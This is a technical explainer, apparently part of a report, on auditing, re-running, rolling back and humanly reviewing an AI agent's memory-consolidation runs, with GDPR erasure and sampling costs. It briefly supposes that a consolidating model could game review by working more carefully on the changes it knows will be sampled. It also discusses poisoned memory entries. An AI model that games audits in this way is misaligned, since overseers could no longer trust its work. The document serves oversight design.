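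Where both laws apply, it isn't obvious which one prevails. GDPR makes an exception for data that another law requires an organisation to keep, but Articles 19 and 26 set their six-month minimum unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. A cautious team would record that each change happened and keep that record for at least six months, but design it so that personal details can be erased sooner. Claude's platform guarantees old versions for only 30 days, so the team couldn't rely on it for this.

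The closest official guidance concerns blockchains, which are also built so that nobody can remove old records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the board changed little from its 2025 draft and rejected technical difficulty as an excuse for failing to comply. An operator therefore can't expect to refuse an erasure request just because its log has no way to delete. MutMem would have this problem, because it can erase a memory only by destroying the whole store.

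### Three ways to erase text from a log

**Redaction** removes the text but keeps a record that something was there. It is easy to understand and works with an ordinary database. But it reaches only the copies the team finds, and the text may survive in backups, exports or an auditor's files. The remaining fields can also identify someone, as a path like /people/lee-leave.md would. Claude's redaction erases the path and hash along with the text, which protects privacy better but leaves no hash to check a surviving copy against.

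**Destroying the encryption key** makes every encrypted copy of an entry unreadable, including those in backups. The system encrypts each entry with a separate key and puts only the encrypted text in the log. The team can then erase an entry by destroying its key, without changing the log, so every proof still works.

Deleting the key fails if anyone has kept a copy of it or of the unencrypted text. Encryption also weakens as computers and methods of attack improve. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* reports a warning in the board's draft that even perfect encryption will become outdated if the data stays on a blockchain forever. It is therefore safer to delete the encrypted text too, where possible. One key per person would simplify erasure requests, but Lee's note also mentions Dana, and erasing it for one of them would erase it for both. A separate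 key for each entry, with an index of the people mentioned, lets the team decide entry by entry what to erase.

**Keeping only hashes** means storing the text in an ordinary database and putting just its hash in the log. 2B Advice's *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025) says the board prefers this approach in the draft. Erasing the text leaves the log unchanged, and if a copy turns up later, an auditor can check it against the hash.

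Short texts are easy to guess from their hashes, however. Suppose a former employee obtains the hash of Lee's note and knows that such notes read "[name] approves while [name] is on leave until [date]". In a company of 1,000 people, there are about 1,000 × 999 × 365, or 365 million, possible notes. At ten million guesses a second, a computer could try them all in under 40 seconds. A match would reveal the erased text. The hash could come from an inclusion proof, since each proof contains the hash of a neighbouring record.

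The remedy is to add a long random value to each text before hashing it:

hash in the log = H(random value ‖ text)

The random value has to be stored with the text, outside the log, and erased with it. Without that value, nobody can test a guess about the erased text against the hash. An ordinary salt (a random value stored openly beside the hash) would not be enough, because the guesser could read it. A keyed hash, which uses one secret for many entries, stops outsiders from testing guesses, but anyone with the secret can still do so after the text is erased.

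| Method | What remains | What an auditor can still check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Time, writer and who erased it | That an entry existed and someone removed it | Copies elsewhere |
| Destroying the key | Encrypted text | That the log is unaltered | A surviving key, or weaker encryption in future |
| Hash only, with an erasable random value | A hash that nobody can test | That the log is unaltered | Surviving copies of the text or the random value |

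For most memory stores, the last method is the best basis for a log. Encrypting the text kept outside the log also lets the team make old backups unreadable. Even so, a leftover hash or tombstone might legally count as personal data if the company can still connect it to someone. According to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026), the board opened draft guidance on anonymisation for comment this summer. That guidance may clarify when such leftovers count as personal data.

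Erasure also limits what the overseer can audit. Once Lee's note is gone, the team can still use the log to prove that run-7 used the note to write m3, but nobody can check whether the note supported the result. If the team audits each run promptly, it can record its verdict while the evidence still exists. The team also has to trace and deal with whatever the agent derived from the erased note, since m3 still names Lee.

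## Re-running and reversing a consolidation

With a protected record of a consolidation run, an overseer can also repeat the run to find out why it went wrong, and reverse the harmful changes. People use "repeat" for three different tests.

A **replay** applies the recorded outputs again without calling the model. For run-7, software would apply the saved edits to the saved store and compare the result with the store the agent received. A mismatch would mean the log is incomplete.

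A **re-run** sends the saved inputs to the model again. It tests whether the model usually turns the notes about Dana and Lee into "Lee approves deploys" or did so once by chance.

A **robustness test** changes the inputs, for example by putting Lee's note before Dana's. If the merged note then names a different person, the result depended on the order of the notes, which shouldn't matter.

A team that says it "reproduced" a run should specify whether it replayed the recorded run or ran the model again, because even a perfect replay doesn't show what the model would write next time.

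### What to save

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the causes of variation in AI agents by where they enter the system. A random seed, which makes a computer's random choices repeatable, controls only the choice of words. It can't stop a web page from changing between runs or a database from timing out, so a team that wants to re-run a consolidation has to save more than the seed.

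| What to save | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The store as it stood at the start | The model works from different notes |
| The transcripts, in the order the model read them | A different order can produce a different memory |
| The full prompt of every model call | Nobody can tell what the software cut or selected before the model saw it |
| The developer's instructions | A bad instruction looks like a model error |
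| The exact model version | A different model writes the new result |
| Sampling settings, and the seed if there is one | The re-run is more or less random than the original |
| The result of every tool call | A search or file read returns something new |
| The version of the surrounding code | The same model output leads to a different edit |

The full prompts are the most useful item because they let an overseer re-run a single call. Repeating a whole run is harder to interpret because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, one different word early on can lead to a different tool call, which changes everything the model reads afterwards. To investigate m3, it is better to repeat only the call that wrote it.

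### Lessons from re-running scientific code

Scientists have tried for years to make computer analyses repeatable, and often fail even when no language model is involved. Many publish their work as Jupyter notebooks, which store code alongside its results, so anyone can rerun the code and compare the results.

In 2019, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues tried to re-run 863,878 notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub for *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*. Only 24.11% ran without errors, and 4.03% gave the same results, about one in six of those that ran. The method may explain some of the mismatches, since it followed the saved execution order and skipped code cells that the notebook's author had never run. The most common errors came from missing software, undefined variables and missing data files.

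A list of required software came with 118,483 of the notebooks, but installing that software failed for 75,059 of them. Pimentel and colleagues point to capture tools such as ReproZip, which automatically collect the libraries and data a program uses. The equivalent for a consolidation run is software that logs every input as the model receives it, because a list compiled manually by a developer is likely to be incomplete.

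Containers, which package a program with the software it needs, solve part of the problem. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026) used them to re-run 443 notebooks linked to biomedical papers. Containers fixed the installation errors in 64 of 96 repositories, but only 59 notebooks ran without errors, and only 15 (3.4%) completely matched the original. Many still lacked a module or a data file, and 114 contained code that can give a different result each time, such as a random number or the current date. A consolidating model's output can also vary between runs, so saving its software environment won't be enough to reproduce that output.

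### Why models vary even at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

Running a model again on the same input often doesn't produce the same output, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York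 City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. A different order can change the rounding slightly, which can change the model's output when two tokens are almost equally probable. An overseer's re-run may therefore differ from the original only because the batch was a different size.

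The researchers fixed this by making the order of additions independent of the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the best version of the fix and 26 seconds without it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later system, LLM-42, which makes only selected requests repeatable, so most of the slowdown affects only those requests. A team that hosts its own model could select only its consolidation requests.

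Teams that use a hosted model have less control. *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted services currently offer no guarantee of repeatable output, and quotes Anthropic's warning that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". Some models don't use the temperature setting. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's own service returns an error if a developer sets a temperature for one of its reasoning models, but the same request succeeds through the intermediary OpenRouter. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. A log can therefore record "temperature 0" for a run in which the setting had no effect.

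An overseer should use the original settings for the re-runs rather than switch to temperature zero. Suppose the original run used a higher temperature and the model was 55% likely to drop Lee's end date. At zero, it would probably drop the date nearly every time, which would make a nearly even chance look like a strong tendency.

Close decisions are also the ones most affected by hardware and batch size. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift across several processor types, batch sizes and models. The shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

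### When the model has changed or gone

Providers may put a new version of a model behind an old name without announcing it (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). They also retire old models, after which an overseer can no longer re-run the consolidation but can still replay it, because a replay doesn't need the model.

Re-running the saved inputs on a newer model shows only how the newer model handles them. If it keeps Lee's end date, that is a good reason to use it from now on, but nobody can now find out whether the old model would have dropped the date every time or only once.

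It is therefore best to re-run risky changes soon after the original run and save the results. A team that expects to need re-runs years later could use an open model and keep a copy of its weights. It should also record the processor type and software versions, because even a repeatable calculation can give a different result on other hardware.

### How to read several re-runs

Suppose an overseer takes the call that wrote m3 and repeats it ten times. The wording will vary, so the overseer should compare which notes the model merged and which facts it kept in each run.

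If the end date is missing from every re-run, the model or its instructions have a consistent fault. Other entries probably have the same fault, so the team should change the instructions and search earlier runs for lost dates. If only the original lost the date, the error was probably rare. Restoring the date fixes this entry, but similar errors may have affected others, and changing the instructions may not prevent them. If about half the re-runs lose the date, the instructions may leave open whether to keep it, and a person should decide.

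Ten re-runs give only a rough estimate of how often a fault occurs. A fault that occurs in 10% of runs has about a 35% chance of appearing in none of the ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If a fault appears in all ten, its true rate could still be as low as 74%, with 95% confidence.

Re-runs can all agree on a false entry because they use the same notes, model and instructions. If Dana never had the authority to approve deploys, ten re-runs could all repeat the error in her note.

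### ReplayLens: changing one relationship at a time

Re-running a decision can show that it is stable without showing what it depends on. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what a decision depends on by making controlled changes to an agent's stored history, which is a list of past actions with scores. If strategy A scored 0.9 and strategy B scored 0.1, an agent that now chooses A might be following the scores, preferring the name "A" or picking whatever comes first in the list.

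Xu and colleagues make four kinds of change:

- They swap the scores, so that A has 0.1 and B has 0.9.
- They move each action to a new position together with its score.
- They rename the actions in both the history and the list of choices.
- They move the names but leave the scores where they are, which changes both the pairing and the position of each name.

After each change, they rebuild the memory in the same way and ask the agent the same question. An agent that follows the scores should switch to B after the swap, but its choice shouldn't change when the pairs move or the names change.

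Because models vary between calls, the researchers ask each question twice and subtract the ordinary variation:

effect of the change = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within a version

If 30% of decisions differ between the original and altered histories, but 20% differ when the same history is run twice, the alteration accounts for only 10 percentage points.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 48 histories with 24 records each. After this correction, reassigning the scores changed 80.7% of its decisions, while moving intact pairs or renaming everything consistently changed none. It always picked the strategy with the best average score. When the researchers hid the scores, changing readable names did affect its choices.

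Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such differences. In another experiment, the researchers trained five sets of two small memory systems. The two systems in each set made identical decisions on the ordinary tests, but moving intact pairs changed 54% to 80% of the decisions in one system and none in the other.

An overseer who restores a memory from a backup by feeding events back in should keep them in their original order. In one memory design, which kept only the 16 most recently arrived records, feeding in the same events in a different order changed the stored summaries in all 64 test cases. Three other designs were unaffected. In a later test, the reordering changed 57% of decisions but lowered the average score only from 0.673 to 0.668.

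Wrong scores did much more damage. In one test, GPT-6 Astra started with eight past trials, ran three new experiments and submitted a final design. Its designs averaged 0.618 with correct scores and 0.359 with reassigned ones. A random search that started from the same reassigned scores reached 0.443. The agent relied so heavily on the false history that the three new experiments didn't correct it. In 24 debugging tasks, reassigned scores lowered the average result on hidden tests from 1.000 to 0.875.

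Because Xu and colleagues designed the main histories so that competing rules would give different answers, the percentages don't predict how often real agents would change their answers. The method works best for records with a clear action, score and position, which most written notes lack, but an overseer can adapt it to text. Swapping the names "Dana" and "Lee" throughout both notes should swap the name in m3 too. If the model still writes "Lee", something other than the notes' content is affecting the result.

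### How to reverse a bad change

After finding that an entry is wrong, the overseer has to undo its effects. There is little evidence on how well this works. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported the success rate or cost of recovery after a memory store was corrupted.

The simplest method is to restore the whole store. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of an agent's entire memory after every write. A user can describe in ordinary words what to undo, and the software searches short descriptions of the changes to find the right version. After the rollback, the agent can read only that version, so entries from different dates can't contradict one another. But the rollback also removes every good change made after that version.

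Google's Vertex AI instead restores one memory at a time by its revision number. This keeps later work, but it can leave entries the agent derived from the bad memory. For a single bad merge in a busy store, repairing individual entries is usually better, as long as the overseer also traces what the agent derived from them. For m3, the procedure would be as follows.

1. **Find where the error entered.** The overseer pauses consolidation and checks earlier versions. Shekar and colleagues list Git's "bisect" tool among the advantages of storing memory in Git. It tests a version halfway through the history, then halfway through the remaining part, and so on. With a year of nightly versions, about nine tests are enough. Here they lead to run-7, and the two original notes turn out to be sound.

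2. **Follow the lineage graph forward.** The overseer lists every entry derived from m3, then every entry derived from those. Suppose this finds a June release schedule that sends all approvals to Lee. A text search for "Lee" may find others whose links are missing.

3. **Restore or rebuild each entry.** The overseer restores Dana's and Lee's notes because both were correct, and marks Lee's as expired if 14 June has passed. The schedule has no correct earlier version, so the agent has to write it again from its other sources. Links to the original text, such as those in TierMem, make this easier.

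4. **Check what the agent did.** The overseer finds the sessions that read m3 or the schedule and asks Dana to review any deploys that Lee approved after 14 June. Restoring the notes can't undo those deploys.

5. **Check the next consolidation run.** The transcripts still show the agent sending requests to Lee, so the model could derive the same rule again.

A rollback can also cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the team then restores its memory to the previous day. The agent no longer has a record of the payment and may pay again. The remedy Ding and colleagues describe is to record such actions and give the agent the saved result instead of sending the request again. That record has to be kept outside the memory store, or the rollback will erase it too.

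*How well tracing by source works* has at least one test behind it. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports an experiment in which researchers planted 30 harmful entries of five types in a memory store and compared seven ways to clean it. They scored each method from 0 to 1:

score = harmonic mean(harmful entries removed, useful entries kept) × resistance to the harm returning

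Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. The best method removed everything that came from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. It eliminated four of the five types of harmful memory, including harmful text that had passed through a summary. In the fifth type, a harmful instruction was embedded in a true memory from a trusted source. Every automatic method that spared useful memories failed on this type because removing the instruction also removed the fact, so a person needs to separate the two.

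### What remains when a source is removed

An entry derived from a bad source can still be sound if other sources support it independently. A plain list of sources doesn't show whether they support the entry separately or only together. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) solves this problem for databases by recording how sources combine to produce each result.

The method gives each source a letter, then multiplies the letters when a result needs both sources and adds them when either is enough. A semiring is a set of values that can be added and multiplied under most of the usual rules of arithmetic, though not necessarily subtracted.

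Take a memory entry, m, that reads "Lee can approve production deploys until 14 June". It has three sources:

- a: "Lee approves production deploys while Dana is on leave"
- b: "Dana is on leave until 14 June"
- c: a message from the team lead that says the same as m

Sources a and b support the entry only together, while c is enough by itself:

m = a·b + c

To delete a source, the overseer sets its letter to zero. Without a, the expression becomes

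m = 0·b + c = c

Entry m can stay because c still supports it. If c is removed too, the result is zero and m has no support left. A plain list of a, b and c would not distinguish these cases.

In Green and colleagues' example, two database results both come from sources r and s. Their full expressions are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The term 2r² means there are two ways to derive the result using r twice. If s proves unreliable, setting it to zero leaves 2r² for the first result and zero for the second, so only the first result remains.

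Overseers can use the same expression to compute other properties, such as secrecy. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) describes a version in which multiplication takes the stricter of two secrecy levels and addition takes the looser one. If a is secret, b public and c confidential, then a·b is secret and m is confidential, because c alone is enough to derive m. MemLineage's trust rule, by contrast, treats all the parents above its threshold as jointly necessary, so it can't account for an independent, trusted source.

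### Why the method is only approximate for blended text

The method is exact for database queries that select, join and combine rows. Green and colleagues proved that setting a source to zero gives the same answer as deleting it and running the query again. This works because the query follows fixed rules, so the software can track which rows it joined and which were alternatives.

The basic method fails even for a simple total. In an example from Amsterdamer and colleagues, a department has three employees whose salaries of 20, 10 and 15 total 45. If the third employee's record is deleted, the department still has a total, but it is now 30. An expression for the whole row shows whether the row should exist, but not how its value should change. Storing a separate total for every possible set of deletions would require up to 2ⁿ totals for n employees.

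Their solution is to keep a label on each number inside the total:

p₁ ⊗ 20 + p₂ ⊗ 10 + p₃ ⊗ 15

The symbol ⊗ attaches a label to a value. Setting p₃ to zero removes the 15 and leaves 30.

Deleting a source note may change what a merged memory should say without removing the memory, just as deleting a row from a table may change a total without removing it. Unlike the total, though, the text the model would have written without that note can't be calculated with a formula. Someone also has to judge whether both notes were needed to support the memory or whether either was enough, and the model's own account of this may be wrong. A memory that survives the deletion may still contain a phrase from the deleted note.

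The closest equivalent is to remove the source and consolidate the rest again. Because the model's output varies, an overseer can't tell from a single new version what the source contributed. They would need to run the consolidation several times with the source and several times without it, then subtract the ordinary variation, as in ReplayLens. It is usually more practical to use the expression to find the entries at risk and then read them.

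### Handling a deletion request

Suppose Lee exercises the right to erasure described earlier, and the team agrees to delete everything about Lee from the store. Setting a letter to zero shows which entries have lost their support, but not which entries still mention Lee. If the team deleted only a, the entry m = a·b + c would still have support from c, and both m and c name Lee. The team therefore has to set every source about Lee to zero, then read the surviving entries for traces of Lee.

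| Entry | Support | After removing sources about Lee | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lee can approve production deploys until 14 June" | a·b + c | 0 | Delete |
| "Lee approves deploys" (m3) | m1·m2 | 0 | Delete, and restore Dana's note |
| "Production deploys need a named approver" | m1 + m2 | m1 | Keep, after checking the wording |
| "Lee approves June releases; none after noon on Fridays" | m3·m4 | 0 | Write again from the note about Fridays |

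In the last row, the expression gives zero for the whole blended entry, although the part about Fridays still has a good source. If the system had stored the two claims separately, it could have deleted one and kept the other. Dana's restored note also needs checking, because an earlier version might mention Lee.

The team then has to search for any surviving copies in places such as search indexes, summaries, saved prompts and old snapshots. Ding and colleagues found no work that could trace a deletion through every dependent entry, index, summary and action and prove that nothing remained. The team can document what it searched and removed, but it can't promise that no trace is left.

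A later rollback to an old snapshot could bring the deleted notes back. The team should keep a list of erased entry IDs outside the snapshots and have software delete those entries again after every restore, before any agent reads the store. The team also has to do any re-runs of run-7 before the erasure, if the deadline allows.

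## Choosing what people review, and what it costs

Software can record, trace and undo changes with little human help. A person still has to decide whether a doubtful merge was sound, and a large consolidation run can make more changes than anyone has time to read.

### A budget for 800 changes

Suppose a nightly run changes 800 entries. The team saves every version, uses models to estimate the sources of each change and check the new text against them, and then has a person read everything.

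The table shows roughly what this would cost. The second column contains assumptions, though the one for hashes and signatures is close to what Saidi measured. The costs are also based on assumed rates of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for models, 3 cents per gigabyte a month for storage, and $60 an hour for reviewers.

| Item | Assumption for each change | Amount per run | Cost per run |
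|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new text | 2 KB | 1.6 MB | Under 1 cent a month |
| Hashes and signatures | 1 KB | 0.8 MB | Under 1 cent a month |
| Saved prompts and outputs | 40 KB | 32 MB | Under 1 cent a month |
| Estimating sources | 5,000 tokens read, 200 written | 4.2 million tokens | $14.40 |
| Checking against sources | 5,000 tokens read, 200 written | 4.2 million tokens | $14.40 |
| Reading by a person | 1 minute | 13.3 hours | $800 |

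Reading makes up about 97% of the total cost. Even if the model calls cost ten times as much, reading would still cost almost three times as much as the calls. A year of these runs would fill about 13 gigabytes, which would cost less than 40 cents a month to store. Signing the changes would take about 4 seconds at the speed Saidi measured, and committing them to Git would take about 12 seconds. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured for large models, the model calls to estimate the sources would take 2 to 8 hours if run one at a time, or 7 to 25 minutes if run 20 at a time.

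One minute per change is optimistic. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people took nearly four minutes to judge each of an agent's answers from a record of its steps. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), medical experts took 10 to 25 minutes to check each AI summary of about 150 words against notes of about 300 words, though they also checked the links between the texts and proposed corrections. Reviewing 800 changes would take 53 hours at four minutes each and 133 hours at ten.

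The next table shows how the costs change with the size of the run, again at one minute per change.

| Changes in the run | Model calls | Reading every change | Reading 60 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $3 | $80 | $60 |
| 800 | $29 | $800 | $60 |
| 8,000 | $288 | $8,000 | $60 |
| 80,000 | $2,880 | $80,000 | $60 |

If the team reads every change, reading costs more than the model calls, however many changes there are. If it reads a fixed-size sample, the model calls cost more above about 1,700 changes.

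### How many changes to read at random

A random sample works well for common faults. If a share p of the changes has a fault and a reviewer reads n of them, the chance of reading at least one faulty change is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 5% of changes, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one faulty change. A fault in 1% of changes needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The formula assumes that the run is much larger than the sample. In a run of 800 changes, a sample of about 250 would be enough for the 1% fault, because each sound change the reviewer reads raises the share of faulty ones among those left.

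A small random sample will probably miss a single bad edit, such as the merge that sent every deploy request to Lee. A sample of 60 from 800 changes has only a 7.5% chance of including it, and the reviewer would have to read 760 changes to have a 95% chance.

Even if all 60 sampled changes are sound, the fault rate across the run could be nearly 5%, which would mean up to 40 bad edits.

Faults that recur every night are easier to find because reviewers can combine samples from several nights. If a fault affects 1% of changes, reading 60 changes a night for five nights is as likely to find it as reading 300 at once, as long as the model and its instructions stay the same.

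Software that the agent can't influence should draw the sample after the run has ended. If the consolidating model had access to the list of changes a person would read, it could process those more carefully than the rest. The team may also want separate samples for different operations. Merges lose the most information, but if only 80 of the 800 changes are merges, a single sample of 60 will contain only about six of them.

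### Which changes to read every time

A random sample usually misses any single edit, so a person should review every change of the most dangerous types. Software can find most of these changes from the fields in the change record.

| Type of change | How software can find it | Example from the release assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and safety rules | The entry's kind, or words such as "approve" and "never" | "Lee approves deploys" |
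| Deleted constraints | A date, condition or exception that the new text lacks | The loss of "until 14 June" |
| Outside sources | A web page or tool result anywhere in the source links | A web page's claim that urgent fixes can skip approval |
| Wider scope | A change in the scope field, or a lost qualifier | The loss of "production" |
| Heavily used entries | A count of how often the agent retrieves the entry | A note that the agent loads in every session |

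The merge of Dana's and Lee's notes fits three of these types, so a reviewer would almost certainly have seen it.

Suppose these rules flag 80 of the 800 changes. The reviewer reads those 80 and a random 60 of the remaining 720. At one minute each, this takes 2 hours 20 minutes and costs $140, compared with $800 for reading everything. Reading a flagged change costs $1, while running the models on a change costs under 4 cents, so a team would save more by making its rules more precise than by switching to cheaper models.

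The random sample is still necessary because the rules can find only faults that someone anticipated. The sample should include changes that passed the automatic checks, which Liu and Zhao found unreliable.

### Whether reviewers notice bad changes

The sampling figures are correct only if reviewers recognise every bad change they read. No controlled study seems to have tested whether they do so with edits from a consolidation run.

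Ding and colleagues describe research on auditing agent memory as sparse, and shallow where it exists. They counted 88 works on it among the 435 in their survey, but its true share is probably smaller because their searches deliberately favoured subjects such as auditing and rollback. Their most concrete example is an interface that displays an agent's memories as objects, so that a user can edit one and see how the agent's behaviour changes. They attribute the shallowness to missing records. If a system never saved an entry's sources or the actions it led to, an auditor can read only the entry's current text.

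Studies of similar tasks give mixed evidence on whether showing people the sources helps. In the most encouraging study, by Kambhamettu and colleagues, twenty people used AI summaries to answer questions about patients' medical records. For half of the questions, the summaries had links, so people could point at a phrase to highlight the matching passage in the record. When the summary was wrong about the subject of the question, people answered 12.5% of the questions correctly without the links and 70% with them. When the summary was right, the links raised the figure from 75% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The links helped even though they were imperfect, with experts in a separate check rating 129 of 159 as completely correct.

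In that study, however, the question led people to the part of the summary that was wrong. An overseer has to find it first.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set a task closer to an overseer's. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. They saw the usual record of the agent's steps for four answers and an improved display for the other four. The improved display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the relevant step.

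Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the usual record and 77.1% with the improved display. These averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The improved display helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But it also left them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

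A reviewer who catches 13 of every 24 faults needs a larger sample than one who catches them all. If 5% of changes contain a fault, this reviewer would have an 81% chance of catching at least one by reading 60 changes, and would need to read about 110 to have a 95% chance.

The two studies may have reached different results because the medical summaries and notes were short, while the agent's records were long and sometimes lacked the evidence needed to spot the mistake. If so, source links would help most with a memory entry that has two or three short sources, and least with one drawn from 30 sessions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect that people became too confident when they saw green ticks beside requirements the agent had wrongly marked as met. A review screen that ticked every entry a model judged to be supported could have the same effect.

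The study closest to memory editing is *Semantic Commit* (2025). Twelve people added new facts to 30-entry lists, including a financial assistant's memory of its user, and corrected any entries that conflicted with the new facts. They used both a tool that flagged conflicts and ChatGPT's Canvas, a general document editor. Canvas missed every conflict in 18 cases, and in nine of those the participant accepted the result without checking further. Five people skipped entries that the other tool hadn't flagged. Yet eight of the twelve had said they wouldn't trust an AI's changes without checking them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), another study of 12 people, participants often didn't realise they had stopped checking an agent's work properly.

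Flagging the risky changes could therefore make reviewers careless about the rest. A team could put the flagged changes and the random sample in one queue without marking which are which.

### How approval becomes a habit

Asking people to approve every change separately is likely to work badly. The largest experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested approval of commands rather than memory edits. A research company paid 1,053 people to do programming tasks in which Claude Code asked permission before running commands. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

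Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own projects. But a person approving 800 memory edits at one a minute would get past 50 in the first hour.

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. People may review one plan more carefully than each of many commands, although they may also reject a plan because they want something else. The difference is a reason to show reviewers related changes together, such as a merged note beside everything it replaced.

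*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends testing the quality of oversight and having a second person review consequential actions. To test its memory reviewers, a team could add known bad edits to the review queue, but never to the memory store, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss half, the team should shorten the review sessions, improve the display or assign a second reader before relying on any sampling figure.

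### Two review tools

AgentClick shows an agent's proposals in a web browser, where a person can edit them before the agent continues. Its memory page lists the entries the agent has loaded and any proposed updates (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026). The page also shows the summary the agent writes when a conversation gets too long, so that the user can restore something important before the agent saves the summary.

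The evidence for AgentClick consists of three demonstrations, in which a user changed a plan, adjusted the tone of an email and used a phone to approve an email. None of them tested the memory page. The tool also relies on written instructions that tell the agent to submit its proposals, so an agent that ignored them could presumably write to memory without review. To prevent this, the team would have to remove the agent's direct write access.

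The evidence for MemoSync, a research tool for programmers, is much better. When the user makes a request, MemoSync first proposes new entries from the conversation, each with a personal, project or session scope. It then suggests entries from other projects, showing each original beside a version rewritten for the current project. Finally, it lists existing entries that conflict, repeat one another or look outdated. It saves only the changes that the user approves.

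The user also approves the entries the agent will use for the request. While the agent works, it cites those entries in its reply, and the user can stop it if it misapplies one. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the work and reports whether each entry shaped the result, had no visible effect, didn't apply or was violated.

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on 132 people with experience of AI coding assistants. Participants were split into three groups of 44, each with a different kind of agent memory. They all used the same agent to build two rental websites over four sessions, which took about two hours in total.

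| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| How well the stored text matched what users wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Times users inspected memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Times users approved or changed memory | 25.3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Tokens the agent used | 16.9 million | 24.0 million | 20.9 million |

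The agent scored about 50% when working alone with no memory, so only MemoSync's users clearly outperformed it. They inspected and corrected memory far more often than the other groups, but the researchers detected no difference in reported workload or time spent.

The MemoSync study is good evidence that people will review memory if a tool shows it to them while they work. It is weaker evidence that they catch bad edits, because the researchers planted none. Users themselves rated how well the stored text matched what they wanted, and MemoSync's users had already approved the entries they were rating. MemoSync's advantage in task scores appeared in the first session, before much memory could have built up, so other parts of the tool may explain some of it. The study also compared whole systems, so we can't tell from it which feature helped.

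Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One came back from other work to find the tool had flagged an entry the agent hadn't followed, and said they would otherwise have missed it. Several wanted fewer requests for confirmation, especially for simple instructions and preferences they had already stated.

### When to review

Some oversight can happen before a run starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that the developers set limits in advance, planned with their agents, watched them work and reviewed the results. For consolidation, a team could tell the model never to merge notes about who may approve something, which would leave fewer risky merges to read. The team then has to decide when to review the remaining changes.

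Requiring approval before changes take effect gives the most protection, but it delays good changes along with bad ones. If a run ends at 02:16 with 140 changes, a reviewer who starts at 09:00 and spends one minute on each will finish at 11:20. Until then, the agent works from the old store, which still contains any errors the run corrected.

Reviewing changes afterwards avoids that delay, but the queue may go unread. A reviewer with two hours a day can read 120 changes. If the team expects every change to be read and a nightly run makes 800, the backlog grows by 680 a day and reaches 20,400 after 30 days. By then, Claude's platform may have started deleting the old versions the reviewer needs for comparison.

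Reviewing memory only after an incident takes the least effort, and many people already work this way. Ten of the 12 developers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed before building MemoSync usually checked memory only when results went wrong, and one found over a thousand lines in an agent's memory. This approach misses bad entries that never cause a visible failure. By the time an entry does cause one, the agent may have acted on it for weeks and derived other entries from it.

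Combining these approaches would avoid the worst of these problems. The team would hold the 80 flagged changes for approval and let the other 720 take effect at once. A reviewer would read the 60 randomly chosen changes within a day, and the team would keep the full records in case of an incident.

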